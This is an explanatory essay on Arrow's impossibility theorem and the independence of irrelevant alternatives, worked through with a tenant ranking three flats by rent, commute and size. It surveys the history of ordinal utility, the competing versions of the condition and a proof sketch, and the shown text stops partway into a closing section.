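# Arrow's Theorem and the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives When Options Have Several Attributes

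## Ranking options that differ on several attributes

Arrow's impossibility theorem is about combining several rankings of the same things into one. The American economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1950 as a result about merging voters' rankings of candidates or policies, but the mathematics doesn't require voters. Someone who compares flats by rent, commute and size also starts with several rankings and wants one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists applications of this kind in industry and engineering design. The theorem shows that no method using only such rankings can meet every condition on a short list of plausible ones. One of these conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), is much disputed. It requires, roughly, that the overall comparison of two options depend only on how the separate rankings place those two.

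### Three flats

Suppose a tenant has to choose between these flats:

| Flat | Rent | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 euros | 50 minutes | 55 square metres |
| B | 1,000 euros | 20 minutes | 45 square metres |
| C | 1,200 euros | 30 minutes | 70 square metres |

The flats are the *options*, the things she has to rank or choose between. Rent, commute and size are the *attributes*, the respects in which she compares them. She wants to pay less, travel less and have more room, so she can put the flats in order three times, best first:

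- by rent: A, B, C
- by commute: B, C, A
- by size: C, A, B

Each flat ranks first on one attribute, second on another and last on the third. To get a single ranking, she might compare the flats in pairs and prefer whichever wins on more attributes. A beats B, because A is cheaper and larger and B is only closer to work. B beats C, because B is cheaper and closer. C beats A, because C is closer and 15 square metres larger and A is only cheaper, although the first two results imply that A should rank above C.

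This is a *cycle*, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Whichever flat she chooses, another beats it on two of the three attributes. A knockout doesn't help either. If she compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, she ends up with C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B. The flat left out of the first comparison always wins, so the knockout gives her no good reason to choose the winner.

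Most sets of figures do not produce a cycle. If A had only 40 square metres, the order by size would be C, B, A, and counting attributes would put B first, C second and A last. Leaving ties aside, there are six ways to order three flats on one attribute, and so 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways to order them on three. Only 12 of these produce a cycle, and the method ranks the flats in the other 204. But the tenant wants to settle on a method before she has seen the flats, and this one sometimes gives no ranking.

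### Rankings, profiles and rules

A proper ranking is *complete* and *transitive*. If x R y means "x is at least as good as y", a ranking is complete when x R y or y R x holds for every pair of options, with both holding if the two are level. It is transitive when x R y and y R z together imply x R z. Strict preference, x P y, holds when y R x does not. The tenant's pairwise verdicts are complete, since she has one for every pair, but they are not transitive. She has A P B and B P C, which would require A P C, but she has C P A.

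A *profile* is a list with one ranking of the options for each attribute, such as the three lines above. An *aggregation rule* turns every admissible profile into one overall comparison of the options. The admissible profiles may exclude some that we know in advance cannot arise. Counting attributes is an aggregation rule, although it sometimes produces a cycle. Ranking by rent alone is another, which never produces a cycle but ignores the commute and the size.

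Both rules use only *ordinal information*, which is the order of the options without the size of the differences between them. The ranking by rent would be the same whether C cost 1,001 euros or 5,000. *Cardinal information* also includes the size of the differences. The rents in the table are cardinal information because they show that the difference between B and C is 200 euros, twice the difference between A and B.

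One can tell the two apart by asking which changes to the numbers lose nothing that matters. If only order matters, any change that preserves order is allowed. Squaring the three rents gives 810,000, 1,000,000 and 1,440,000, which leaves A cheapest and C most expensive, but the second gap is now about 2.3 times the first. To keep that ratio at 2, one may only multiply all the rents by the same positive number (as when converting euros to dollars), add the same amount to each (such as a fixed heating charge), or do both. Mathematicians call these changes positive linear transformations, and economists call a utility measure cardinal when it is fixed except for such changes.

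### The same pattern among voters

Now suppose three voters replace rent, commute and size. The first ranks three candidates in the order A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the paradox of voting, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet discovered and published in 1785. According to *Introduction* (Suzumura, 2002), the opening chapter of a handbook on social choice, Condorcet's first extended illustration came from economic policy. The three propositions before the voters were that any restriction on commerce is an injustice, that only restrictions placed through general laws can be just, and that restrictions placed by particular orders can be just.

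Condorcet had good reason to compare candidates in pairs, because a candidate who would beat every rival head to head may not have the most first places. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) reproduces an example of his with 60 voters in which candidate A has the most first places. Yet B beats A by 35 votes to 25, and C beats both A, by 37 to 23, and B, by 41 to 19.

He called the cyclic cases "contradictory systems", and in a passage that the MAA also translates he maintained that they arise only when the voters' opinions are uncertain. That explanation may suit voters who are trying to judge a matter of fact, but it doesn't explain the tenant's cycle among the flats, because she knows the rents, travel times and floor areas exactly.

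*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, by the mathematician Kenneth May (1954), was an early step from voters to attributes. It argued that a person who judges by numerous criteria can be expected to have circular preferences, and cited experiments in which people did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, May's explanation was that they preferred one alternative to another when it was better on most criteria, the same method the tenant used.

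### What Arrow asked

Arrow came upon the problem while thinking about companies with many shareholders. He recalled in *The Origins of the Impossibility Theorem* that if time is ignored, all the owners would want the highest profit and so would make the same choice. But when profits lie in the future, owners with different expectations would disagree about which investment policy is best.

*A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (Arrow, 1950) starts from the paradox of voting, with three voters choosing between disarmament, cold war and hot war. Arrow noted that the same paradox had arisen in recent Congresses over federal aid to schools, where the options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools. He took his standard of rationality from consumer theory. A rational community would rank all the alternatives once, then always choose the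 highest-ranked one available. Majority voting cannot always produce such a ranking. Arrow asked more generally whether any other method of turning individual rankings into a collective one could do so while also being satisfactory in other respects.

Earlier writers had studied voting methods one at a time. Condorcet examined pairwise majorities, and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda examined a system of points for rank. Arrow instead wrote down properties that a method ought to have and asked which methods have them. Suzumura illustrates why nobody could check every rule individually. With just two people, three options and no ties, there are 36 profiles, and a rule may assign any of six rankings to each, so there are 6³⁶ rules, or roughly 10²⁸. For the tenant's three attributes, there are 216 profiles and about 10¹⁶⁸ rules. Arrow proved that his conditions contradict one another whenever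 there are at least three options that people may rank in any order, so no rule satisfies them all. He developed the result at book length in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951).

Arrow allowed aggregation rules to use only ordinal information. In his 1950 paper he assumed that no measurement of utility could matter to welfare economics, and that a person's preference ordering therefore describes his tastes completely. In his book he went further and wrote that it made no sense to add one individual's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his point this way: even if somebody could measure how strongly each person prefers one thing to another, nobody could say how strong one person's preference must be to make up for another person's opposite preference. Arrow concluded that information about strength would be of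 no use to an aggregation rule.

### How utility became ordinal

Arrow was following the economics of his day in this. Sixty years earlier, most economists who wrote about utility had thought of it as a quantity. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) traces the change. In 1871 William Stanley Jevons wrote total utility as a function of the amount of a good, but he did not make the unit of utility clear. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth proposed that this unit be the smallest increment of pleasure a person can perceive. Irving Fisher objected in 1892 that economists should not concern themselves with sensations. He held that if someone chooses one thing over another, the first has more utility for that person, and that whether the person acts from pleasure, duty or fear is a matter for psychologists. Fisher still hoped to measure utility from choices, but his method worked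 only if the utility of each good was independent of the others.

After 1900 Vilfredo Pareto tried to build the theory on choices alone. He imagined offering a person two bundles of goods and adjusting one until the person could no longer choose between them. Bundles found this way form an indifference curve, which can be drawn without measuring how much utility any of them yields. In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rebuilt Pareto's analysis, replacing utility with the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one good that makes up for losing a little of another. Hicks's *Value and Capital* (1939) turned this approach into the standard theory of the consumer. Paul Samuelson had shown the year before that nearly all the theory's predictions about demand also follow from a simple assumption that people choose consistently.

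*How cardinal utility entered economic analysis* (Moscati, 2013) shows that cardinal utility in the present sense, which permits only positive linear transformations, entered economics between 1909 and 1944. It took shape together with ordinal utility, so the usual story that economists gave up cardinal for ordinal utility over these decades is slightly too simple.

Economists also disagreed about comparing utility between people. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins attacked adding up different people's utilities to judge an economic policy. Suzumura points out that Robbins denied only that such comparisons have objective validity, not that people make them or that economists may. By the end of the decade many economists wanted to rebuild welfare theory on utilities that were ordinal and not comparable between people, and Arrow adopted both restrictions.

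### Two things that can be ordinal

In this history, "ordinal" described a person's ranking of whole options. A textbook chapter, *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, gives the example of Jill, who lists alternatives on lined paper, with the ones she prefers in higher rows and the ones she finds equally good in the same row. Any numbers can serve as her utilities as long as higher rows get higher numbers. A tenant who writes C at the top, then A, then B could use 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and 0. Jill ranks complete alternatives, and the chapter says their descriptions must include everything that matters to the person choosing. Likewise, in the consumer theory that Arrow describes in his 1950 paper, each alternative is a whole bundle of commodities.

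The rankings by rent, commute and size are also ordinal, but a person's overall preference can be ordinal without being derived from them. The tenant can look at every figure in the table, think about what 200 euros a month would mean to her, and arrive at the order C, A, B. Her overall preference is then ordinal in the economists' sense, although the information she used to form it was not.

Households with the same profile can also have different overall rankings. A nurse on early shifts might put B first and a couple with two children might put C first, though both households agree that A is cheapest, B closest and C largest. Each household's overall ranking is complete and transitive. Or suppose the landlord of C raises the rent from 1,200 euros to 2,500. C was already the most expensive flat, so the profile does not change, and any rule that uses only the profile must compare the flats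 as it did before. The couple may well change their minds, because for them C at 2,500 euros is a different option from C at 1,200, with its own place in their ranking.

An economist who calls utility ordinal is describing the ranking of whole options, while someone who applies Arrow's theorem to a choice between flats assumes that the information on each attribute is ordinal. Much of the argument about what the theorem means for economics depends on this difference.

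## What independence of irrelevant alternatives requires

Suppose the tenant stops caring about size and compares A (900 euros, 50 minutes) with B (1,000 euros, 20 minutes) by rent and commute only. Each flat is better on one attribute, so counting attributes gives a tie. She instead awards three points for first place on an attribute, two for second and one for third. Each flat's total is its *rank sum*, the kind of score Borda examined for elections.

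Then a letting agent offers her another flat, which could be D, at 950 euros and 60 minutes, or E, at 1,100 euros and 30 minutes. First place earns two points when there are two flats and four points when there are four.

| Flats available | Order by rent | Order by commute | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | B, A | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| A, B, D | A, D, B | B, A, D | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
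| A, B, E | A, B, E | B, E, A | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| A, B, D, E | A, D, B, E | B, E, A, D | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

With D on the list, A beats B by 5 points to 4. With E there instead, B beats A by 5 to 4. The tenant has no reason to rent either newcomer, since A is cheaper and closer than D, and B is cheaper and closer than E. But D falls between A and B on rent, which doubles A's lead there from one point to two, and E does the same for B on commute. (Psychologists call a similar pull in people's actual choices the attraction effect.)

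The reversal of A and B can be described in two ways. In the first, the *menu*, meaning the set of available options, changes, and the order of A and B changes too. In the second, the menu stays the same. Suppose the agent has mentioned a third flat, Z, but hasn't yet told her its rent or travel time. If Z has D's rent and travel time, she has one profile, and if it has E's, she has another. In both profiles, rent favours A over B and commute favours B over A. Only Z's position differs, yet the overall order of A and B reverses. Arrow's IIA forbids this second kind of reversal, but people often mistake it for a rule against the first.

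### Arrow's condition

Let X be the set of options, let R₁, …, Rₙ be their rankings on n attributes, and let f be an aggregation rule. Write R|{x, y} for the part of a ranking R that concerns x and y alone. Arrow's IIA, in the form that is now standard, applies to any two options x and y and any two admissible profiles:

If Rᵢ|{x, y} = Rᵢ′|{x, y} for every attribute i, then f(R₁, …, Rₙ)|{x, y} = f(R₁′, …, Rₙ′)|{x, y}.

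If each attribute ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, IIA requires the overall comparison of x and y to be the same too. Ranking them the same way means that x is ahead in both profiles, y is ahead in both, or they are level in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against a shortcut that checks only whether x is at least as good as y on each attribute. Suppose the tenant already lives in flat S and would move to T only if T were better on every attribute. If S and T are level on rent and commute, she stays. If T is better on both, she moves. T is at least as good as S on each attribute in both cases, so the shortcut would rule out her policy. Arrow's IIA permits it because the two profiles rank S and T differently.

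Ranking by rent alone satisfies IIA, and so does counting the attributes that favour each option. Under either rule, the ranking of A and B depends only on which attributes favour A, which favour B and which leave them level. Arrow remarked that his condition makes every method of social choice a kind of voting in this generalised sense. But the kind of voting can differ between pairs. IIA alone would allow rent to decide between A and B while commute decided between B and Z. A stronger condition, neutrality, would require the rule to treat all pairs alike.

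Osborne (1976), in *Irrelevant Alternatives and Social Welfare*, divided the condition into three demands. The social ordering of a set of options must depend only on individual tastes ("individualism"), only on the order of preference ("ordinalism"), and not on anything outside the set ("localism"). An aggregation rule as defined here already meets the attribute versions of the first two, since it takes only attribute rankings as input. IIA adds localism, applied to every pair of options. The division helps in assessing objections to IIA, because some of the best known are really objections to ordinalism.

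Arrow originally wrote the condition in terms of choices. For any menu S within X, let C(S) be the options in S that the overall ranking places highest. If two profiles agree on how every attribute ranks the options in S, then C(S) must be the same for both. If each profile's choices all come from one complete and transitive ranking of X, this condition is equivalent to the pairwise one. Taking S to be {x, y} gives the pairwise condition. Conversely, if the overall ranking of every pair in S is the same for both profiles, C(S) is too.

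### Other conditions with the same name or a similar one

*Menu independence* requires that adding or removing other options does not change the overall comparison of x and y. The attribute rankings of all the options are held fixed. The rank sum violates this condition because A and B tie when only they are available, but A ranks above B when D is added.

A weaker condition, Amartya Sen's condition α, concerns only what a person chooses. It requires that an option chosen from a menu still be chosen when other options are removed. The 2009 paper *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* gives an example of someone who violates it by picking apple pie over brownies, then switching to brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse. Menu independence implies condition α if the person always chooses the top-ranked options, but the reverse is not true, because if she chooses C from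 A, B and C, condition α allows her ranking of A and B to change when C is removed.

The rank sum also breaks condition α, though only the last row of the table shows this. With all four flats available, A and B share first place. If E is removed, A beats B, so B is no longer chosen although it is still available.

The condition that the mathematician John Nash imposed on solutions to bargaining problems is also called IIA. It concerns choices from larger and smaller sets of options. Lahiri (1995), in *A Comment on Nash's Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives Assumption for Choice Problems*, notes that when a person always chooses exactly one option, Nash's condition is formally equivalent to Arrow's "choice axiom". That axiom concerns consistent choices from different sets and is separate from the IIA of the impossibility theorem.

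*Luce's IIA*, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, requires the ratio of the probabilities of choosing x and y to be the same in every menu that contains both. If the tenant would choose A two times in three and B one time in three, the ratio is 2 to 1. If D is then added and she would choose it a quarter of the time, she must choose A half the time and B a quarter of the time. Luce's condition, which some economic models of demand assume, does not involve attribute rankings. Pattanaik and Barrett studied group decisions in which choices are probabilistic. They imposed Luce's axiom on the choices and, as a separate assumption, a probabilistic counterpart of Arrow's IIA on the group's procedure.

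Sorting this out took more than twenty years. *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives* (Blin, 1976) credits Ray (1973) with clarifying how Arrow's condition relates to similarly named ones in economics and psychology, including Luce's, and Hansson (1973) with thoroughly investigating the condition's meaning and its role in the theorem.

### How menu independence leads to Arrow's IIA

The two conditions differ, but they are closely linked logically. Suppose a rule g applies to any menu S and uses only the attribute rankings of the options in S. For a profile p for S, let g(S, p) be the overall ranking that g produces, and let p|T be p with every option outside T deleted.

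Suppose g is menu independent, and let p and q be two profiles for S that rank x and y the same way on every attribute. By menu independence, g(S, p) orders x and y as g({x, y}, p|{x, y}) does, and g(S, q) orders them as g({x, y}, q|{x, y}) does. But p|{x, y} and q|{x, y}, the restrictions of p and q to x and y, are the same profile. Therefore g(S, p) and g(S, q) order x and y the same way, which is what Arrow's IIA requires.

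Conversely, suppose a rule f ranks the whole set X and satisfies Arrow's IIA. We can extend f to a smaller menu S with profile p by taking any admissible profile for X that agrees with p on S, applying f, and ignoring the options outside S. (If f has an unrestricted domain, such a profile always exists, because we can put the missing options at the bottom of each attribute ranking.) The choice of profile doesn't matter, because all such profiles rank each pair in S the same way on every attribute, so by IIA f orders the pair the same way. If the menu shrinks from S to T, the profile we used for S still agrees with p on T, so every pair in T keeps its order. The extended rule is therefore menu independent, and it is complete and transitive wherever f is.

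The first half of the proof needs the assumption that g ignores everything outside the menu. Suppose that Z is the flat with E's figures and that the tenant works out rank sums for A, B and Z once, then keeps the resulting order even if the menu changes. If somebody else rents Z, she still puts B above A, by 5 points to 4. Her comparisons are menu independent, and her choices satisfy condition α. But they break Arrow's IIA, because her ranking of A and B depends on the figures of a flat that is no longer on the menu. If Z had had D's figures, she would have put A above B.

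Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, draw the same distinction under different names. Under their "IIA", the evaluation of a menu cannot depend on preferences over alternatives outside it. A rank sum recalculated for each menu satisfies this condition but violates menu independence. They point out that the pairwise condition, which they call binary IIA, follows from their IIA only if menu independence is also assumed. They argue that Arrow assumed menu independence without listing it as an axiom.

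This is fair about the list, but Arrow knew he was relying on a similar assumption. In the 1950 paper, he explained that his first condition, which requires the rule to produce a true ordering, makes choices consistent when the set of alternatives varies and individual orderings stay fixed. The independence condition covers the case where the orderings vary and the set stays fixed. Menu independence follows from the idea that society ranks all the alternatives once and then chooses the best available.

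Sen showed in 1993, as Peitler and Schlag report, that giving up menu independence does not avoid the impossibility if the pairwise condition stays. Peitler and Schlag instead weaken either menu independence or their own broader IIA, and they let the rule use cardinal utilities. Each version leads to adding up people's utilities, scaled from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. The worst and best options are taken from the menu in one version and from all possible options in the other.

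Voting theorists now sometimes combine the two demands into one condition. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) distinguishes a fixed-candidate IIA, which compares profiles with the same candidates, from a variable-candidate IIA, which also compares profiles with different candidates. The variable-candidate version would forbid the reversal between A and B both when D replaces E on the menu and when Z only changes position. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022) calls this version simply IIA and mentions the other only in a footnote, so readers still have to check how a paper defines the term.

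### The candidate who dies

Part of the confusion began with Arrow's illustration. He imagined an election in which every voter ranks all the candidates and then one candidate dies. He wrote that we should surely find the winner by "blotting out completely the dead candidate's name" from each list and considering the order of the others. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day.

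But when a candidate dies, every voter may still rank the candidates as before, even though one is no longer available. The example changes which candidates are available and keeps preferences fixed, whereas Arrow's condition keeps the available candidates fixed and lets preferences change. Blin says that Plott and Hansson both noticed this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hansson's view that Arrow had confused his condition with another one, and notes that Bordes and Tideman defended a contrary view in 1991.

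Arrow's numerical example has the same feature but is easy to repair. Three voters rank four candidates, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the four places. Two voters have the order x, y, z, w and the third has z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points to z's 8. If y drops out and the places are worth 3, 2 and 1, then x and z tie at 7 each, even though every voter ranked y below x, so menu independence fails. Suppose instead that y stays in the race but moves to the bottom of every list. The lists become x, z, w, y twice and z, w, x, y once, and x and z tie at 10 each. This violates Arrow's IIA, because x no longer wins outright although no voter has changed how they rank x against z.

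The example of the dead candidate can also support IIA indirectly, through the proof above, if one accepts two premises. The first is menu independence, which here means that the death should not change how the survivors compare. The second is that the rule ignores everything outside the menu, so that after the death only the rankings of the survivors should count. Together these premises imply Arrow's IIA.

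Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, rejects the second step. He argues that if the winner of an election dies, how voters ranked the winner against the other candidates may still help us judge which of the others is best. The dead candidate is "irrelevant as a candidate, but not informationally irrelevant". Whether the tenant should agree with him about a flat that someone else has just rented depends on what she could still learn from its position.

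### Observability and strategic voting

In the second edition of his book (1963), Arrow gave a different argument for IIA, that social judgements should rest on what can be observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that one could ideally observe all preferences among the available alternatives, but could not observe preferences among alternatives that are not feasible. The encyclopedia, citing Hansson, objects that this argument seems to apply only to the one set of options that is actually feasible, while Arrow's condition applies to every set S within X. If A, B and Z are all available, voters' preferences about Z are as observable as any others, but IIA still forbids using them to compare A with B.

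The argument is weaker still for flats. The order by rent comes from advertisements, so the tenant can also look up the rent of a flat that somebody else rented last week.

The tenant has a better reason to want IIA: without it, she would have to decide which flats to count. Besides A and B, she could rank only the flats she has visited, the forty on a website, or every flat in the city. If she adds three at 910, 920 and 930 euros, all more than an hour from her work, A gets 5 points on rent and B gets 1, while B gets 5 on commute and A gets 4. A now wins by 9 points to 6, where the two had been level, although the difference in rent is still 100 euros. Pearce quotes Sen making the general point in 1987 that a small interval can contain many alternatives while a large one contains none. Because the tenant knows the rents, she can see the size of the interval without counting the flats in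 it.

Blin considered strategic voting the strongest reason for IIA. A voting procedure is *strategy-proof* if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that with three or more alternatives, only dictatorial procedures are strategy-proof. Satterthwaite also found a one-to-one correspondence between strategy-proof procedures and ranking rules that satisfy the Pareto condition and IIA. According to Blin, Condorcet had warned the French Academy of Science two centuries earlier that members could easily manipulate Borda's points, and Borda replied that his system was only for honest men.

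Suppose the tenant ranks the flats by rent and her partner, who wants B, ranks them by commute. With D on the list, the true commute order is B, A, D, and A wins. If he reports B, D, A instead, all three flats tie on 4 points. But anyone with a journey planner can detect the false report, and if the tenant looks up the times herself, she doesn't have to rely on him. The argument applies to attributes only where the rankings come from people with something to gain, as might happen if separate departments of a firm each ranked a set of bids. Even there, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limits what IIA can achieve, since the only fully strategy-proof rule would let one department decide everything.

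The letting agent is a greater threat to her than the partner. An agent who wants to let A can steer her towards it by showing her D as well, without lying about rents or travel times. Menu independence would protect her from that.

### Solomon, the children and the last apple

Gerry Mackie objects to the word "irrelevant", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It seems right that the social ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush in the 2000 US presidential election should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But IIA also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Similarly, IIA excludes the position of a third flat whether that flat is on the tenant's shortlist or in another country, and the name of the condition doesn't justify this. However, Mackie's point doesn't show that the position of the third flat contains useful information.

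*Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) discusses Ariel Rubinstein's condition from 1980, which is weaker than independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this condition, the social ranking of A and B may depend on how each compares with a third candidate C, but not on how C compares with a fourth candidate D. The paper calls this the independence of irrelevant defeats. Rank sums satisfy a version of it for attributes, because a flat's points on an attribute depend only on how many other flats it beats there.

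The judgement of Solomon, an example Pearce credits to the economist Piotr Dworczak, is a case where the third option clearly matters. Two women claim a baby. Solomon can give it to the first woman (I), give it to the second (II), or cut it in half (III). If the first woman ranks the options I, II, III and the second ranks them II, III, I, the first gets the baby. If the rankings are I, III, II and II, I, III, the second gets it. In both cases each woman would rather have the baby herself than let the other have it, so IIA would require the same verdict. Solomon's verdict depends on where each woman ranks III because that reveals what sort of claimant she is, whereas a ranking of flats by rent reveals nothing comparable about anyone.

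Pearce also gives a general argument that a rational and sympathetic observer would always have a use for the information that IIA excludes. The observer has to rank options for a group and hears only each person's ranking. She doesn't know what the options would be like for these people, but she has views about what is probable and revises them consistently. She respects unanimous preferences and, because the people were numbered at random, treats them all alike. Her way of ranking then meets all of Arrow's conditions other than IIA, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate IIA.

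Unlike Pearce's observer, the tenant knows which ranking is by rent and may care about it more, so she has no reason to treat the attributes alike. Pearce later drops the assumption of equal treatment, and his conclusion then holds for anyone who doesn't want a single individual, or here a single attribute, to decide everything. More important, his observer values the rankings as clues to something hidden, while the tenant can see the rents and travel times themselves. She finds out nothing new about the 100 euros by learning that D lies between A and B. His argument fits attributes better when she has only a ranking. If a friend visits six flats and ranks them by noise, with A first and B last, the tenant may reasonably guess that A and B differ more in noise than if they had been ranked next to each other.

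In Pearce's best-known example, four kindergarten children prefer option x and a fifth prefers option y, so x looks better. Then we learn that the four get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that will be treated only under y. Nobody's ranking has changed, but anyone would now choose y. As Pearce says, IIA is satisfied vacuously because there are only two options. In Osborne's terms, Pearce is objecting to ordinalism.

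Peitler and Schlag use the example to argue against IIA by adding four imaginary options. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. Compared with these outcomes, the step from y to x is a tiny gain for four children and an enormous loss for the fifth. IIA would forbid the comparison because the imaginary options are not available. But Peitler and Schlag also give the children cardinal utilities, and these show the size of the gain and the loss, which a ranking alone need not show, however many options one adds.

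The example is equally strong when applied to attributes. Suppose one flat is a euro cheaper, a minute closer, a square metre larger and slightly sunnier than another, but has a dangerous gas leak. It is better on four of the five attributes, but no sensible person would rent it. This is a reason to use more information than rankings, but it doesn't support rank sums, which would also put the flat with the leak first if these were the only two flats.

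Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims or values. Suppose a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing. She takes nothing, out of politeness, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Her choices are not irrational, but they violate condition α because she chooses an apple from the larger menu and refuses the same apple from the smaller one.

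Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show how to accommodate her choices. They list the choices that a norm forbids on each menu, here taking the last apple, and require only that she choose the best of what remains. She can then prefer an apple to nothing on every menu. Another way is to count politeness as an attribute. Taking an apple is less polite than taking nothing when there is only one apple, but not when there are two. The politeness ranking therefore changes with the menu, so even a rule that meets Arrow's IIA may rank taking the apple and taking nothing differently on the two menus.

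People can also learn something about the options from what else is on the menu. In an example that Blin adapts from Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner in an unknown restaurant plays safe and orders steak rather than spaghetti. He then learns that there is lobster, takes this as a sign of a good kitchen and asks for the spaghetti. The tenant might learn something similar if D were in the same building as A and surprisingly cheap. But in the case at the start of this section, D tells her nothing new about A or B, and good manners are not at issue. The rents of A and B and the journeys from them are the same as before the agent rang, and she has no better reason to prefer A.

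## Why no ordinal rule meets all of Arrow's conditions

Two of the tenant's methods have each failed one of Arrow's conditions. Counting attributes can produce a cycle, and with rank sums the figures of a third flat can reverse the order of two others. Ranking by rent alone does neither, but then a flat that costs one euro less wins however far it is from her work. Arrow's theorem shows that she won't find a better rule by searching longer, as long as the rule uses only attribute rankings and has to meet these four conditions:

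1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
2. Overall ranking: the result is always complete and transitive.
3. Dominance: if every attribute ranks x above y, then x P y.
4. Arrow's IIA: the overall comparison of x and y depends only on how each attribute ranks x and y.

Suppose there are at least three options and at least two, but finitely many, attributes. According to the theorem, any rule that meets all four conditions has a *deciding attribute*, meaning an attribute d such that, for every profile and any two options x and y, x P y whenever d ranks x above y. The four conditions are consistent, since ranking by rent alone meets them all. Textbooks usually add a fifth condition, that no attribute may decide, and state the theorem as the impossibility of meeting all five.

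The impossibility requires at least three options, because a cycle does. With only two flats, counting how many of the three attributes favour each one meets all four conditions, and no single attribute decides the result. Unrestricted domain also covers more than the 216 profiles in the first example, which left out ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that with ties there are 13 ways to rank three options, which makes 13³ = 2,197 profiles for three attributes.

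Arrow's proof works with sets of attributes. The textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* presents a version close to the one in his second edition, and the proof below uses the same ideas. Let G be a set of attributes.

- G *prevails* for x over y if x P y whenever every attribute in G ranks x above y and every other attribute ranks y above x.
- G is *decisive* for x over y if x P y whenever every attribute in G ranks x above y, however the other attributes rank them.

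A decisive set wins with or without opposition, so it also prevails. IIA lets us show that a set prevails from a single profile. If G ranks x above y, everything outside G ranks y above x, and the rule ranks x above y, then the rule must also rank x above y in every other profile where G and the rest rank the pair this way.

### From one pair to every pair

Suppose G prevails for x over y, and let z be any third option. G is then decisive for x over z. To see this, take any profile p in which every attribute in G ranks x above z, and build a second profile q:

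- Each attribute in G has the order x, y, z.
- Each other attribute puts y first, followed by x and z in whatever order they have in p, or level if they are level there.

Any further options can go at the bottom. Unrestricted domain ensures that the rule gives a result for q, and that result must be as follows:

1. x P y in q, because G prevails for x over y.
2. y P z in q, because every attribute ranks y above z (dominance).
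3. x P z in q (transitivity).
4. x P z in p, because p and q rank x and z the same way on every attribute (IIA).

A symmetric argument shows that G is also decisive for z over y. This time each attribute in G has the order z, x, y, and each other attribute puts x last and keeps z and y in the order they have in p. Then z P x by dominance and x P y because G prevails, so z P y by transitivity. By IIA, z P y also holds in p.

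So if G prevails on one pair, we can replace either member with a third option, and G is decisive on the new pair. By repeating this step, we can show that G is decisive on every pair. From x over y we get x over z, then y over z, then y over x, which is the original pair in reverse. With more options, we get from x over y to x over v and then to u over v.

IIA alone would allow rent to determine the ranking of some pairs of flats and commute the ranking of others. Adding dominance and transitivity rules this out. The textbook chapter calls this step contagion, and Sen called it field expansion. Cato notes that most proofs begin with field expansion and then use a second step, group contraction, but gives a proof that doesn't need field expansion.

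### From many attributes to one

The set of all attributes is decisive, by dominance. Now take any decisive set G with at least two attributes and divide it into two parts, G₁ and G₂, with at least one attribute in each. Consider this profile for three options a, b and c:

| Attributes | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Those in G₁ | a, b, c |
| Those in G₂ | b, c, a |
| All others | c, a, b |

It has the same pattern as the tenant's rankings by rent, commute and size.

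1. b P c, because every attribute in G ranks b above c and G is decisive.
2. Either a P c or c R a, because the overall ranking is complete.
3. If a P c, then G₁ has won against every other attribute, since only G₁ ranks a above c. By IIA, G₁ prevails for a over c, so by the previous step it is decisive on every pair.
4. If c R a, then b P c and c R a together give b P a (transitivity). Only G₂ ranks b above a, so by IIA G₂ prevails for b over a and is decisive on every pair.

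However the rule ranks a and c, one of the two parts is decisive. We can divide that part in the same way, and repeat until only one attribute is left. That attribute is the deciding one, which completes the proof. If we halve the set each time, a hundred attributes need at most seven divisions. The theorem requires a finite number of attributes because otherwise the dividing might never end.

The argument has no gaps. In *Theory Arrow*, Gammie wrote out Sen's 1970 version of the proof for a computer to check. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up one of the conditions or use more information than rankings.

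### Rent against commute

With just two attributes, the original three flats rank A, B, C by rent and B, C, A by commute. B is cheaper and closer than C, so B ranks above C by dominance. The tenant still has to compare A with C. A costs 300 euros less but is 20 minutes further from her work.

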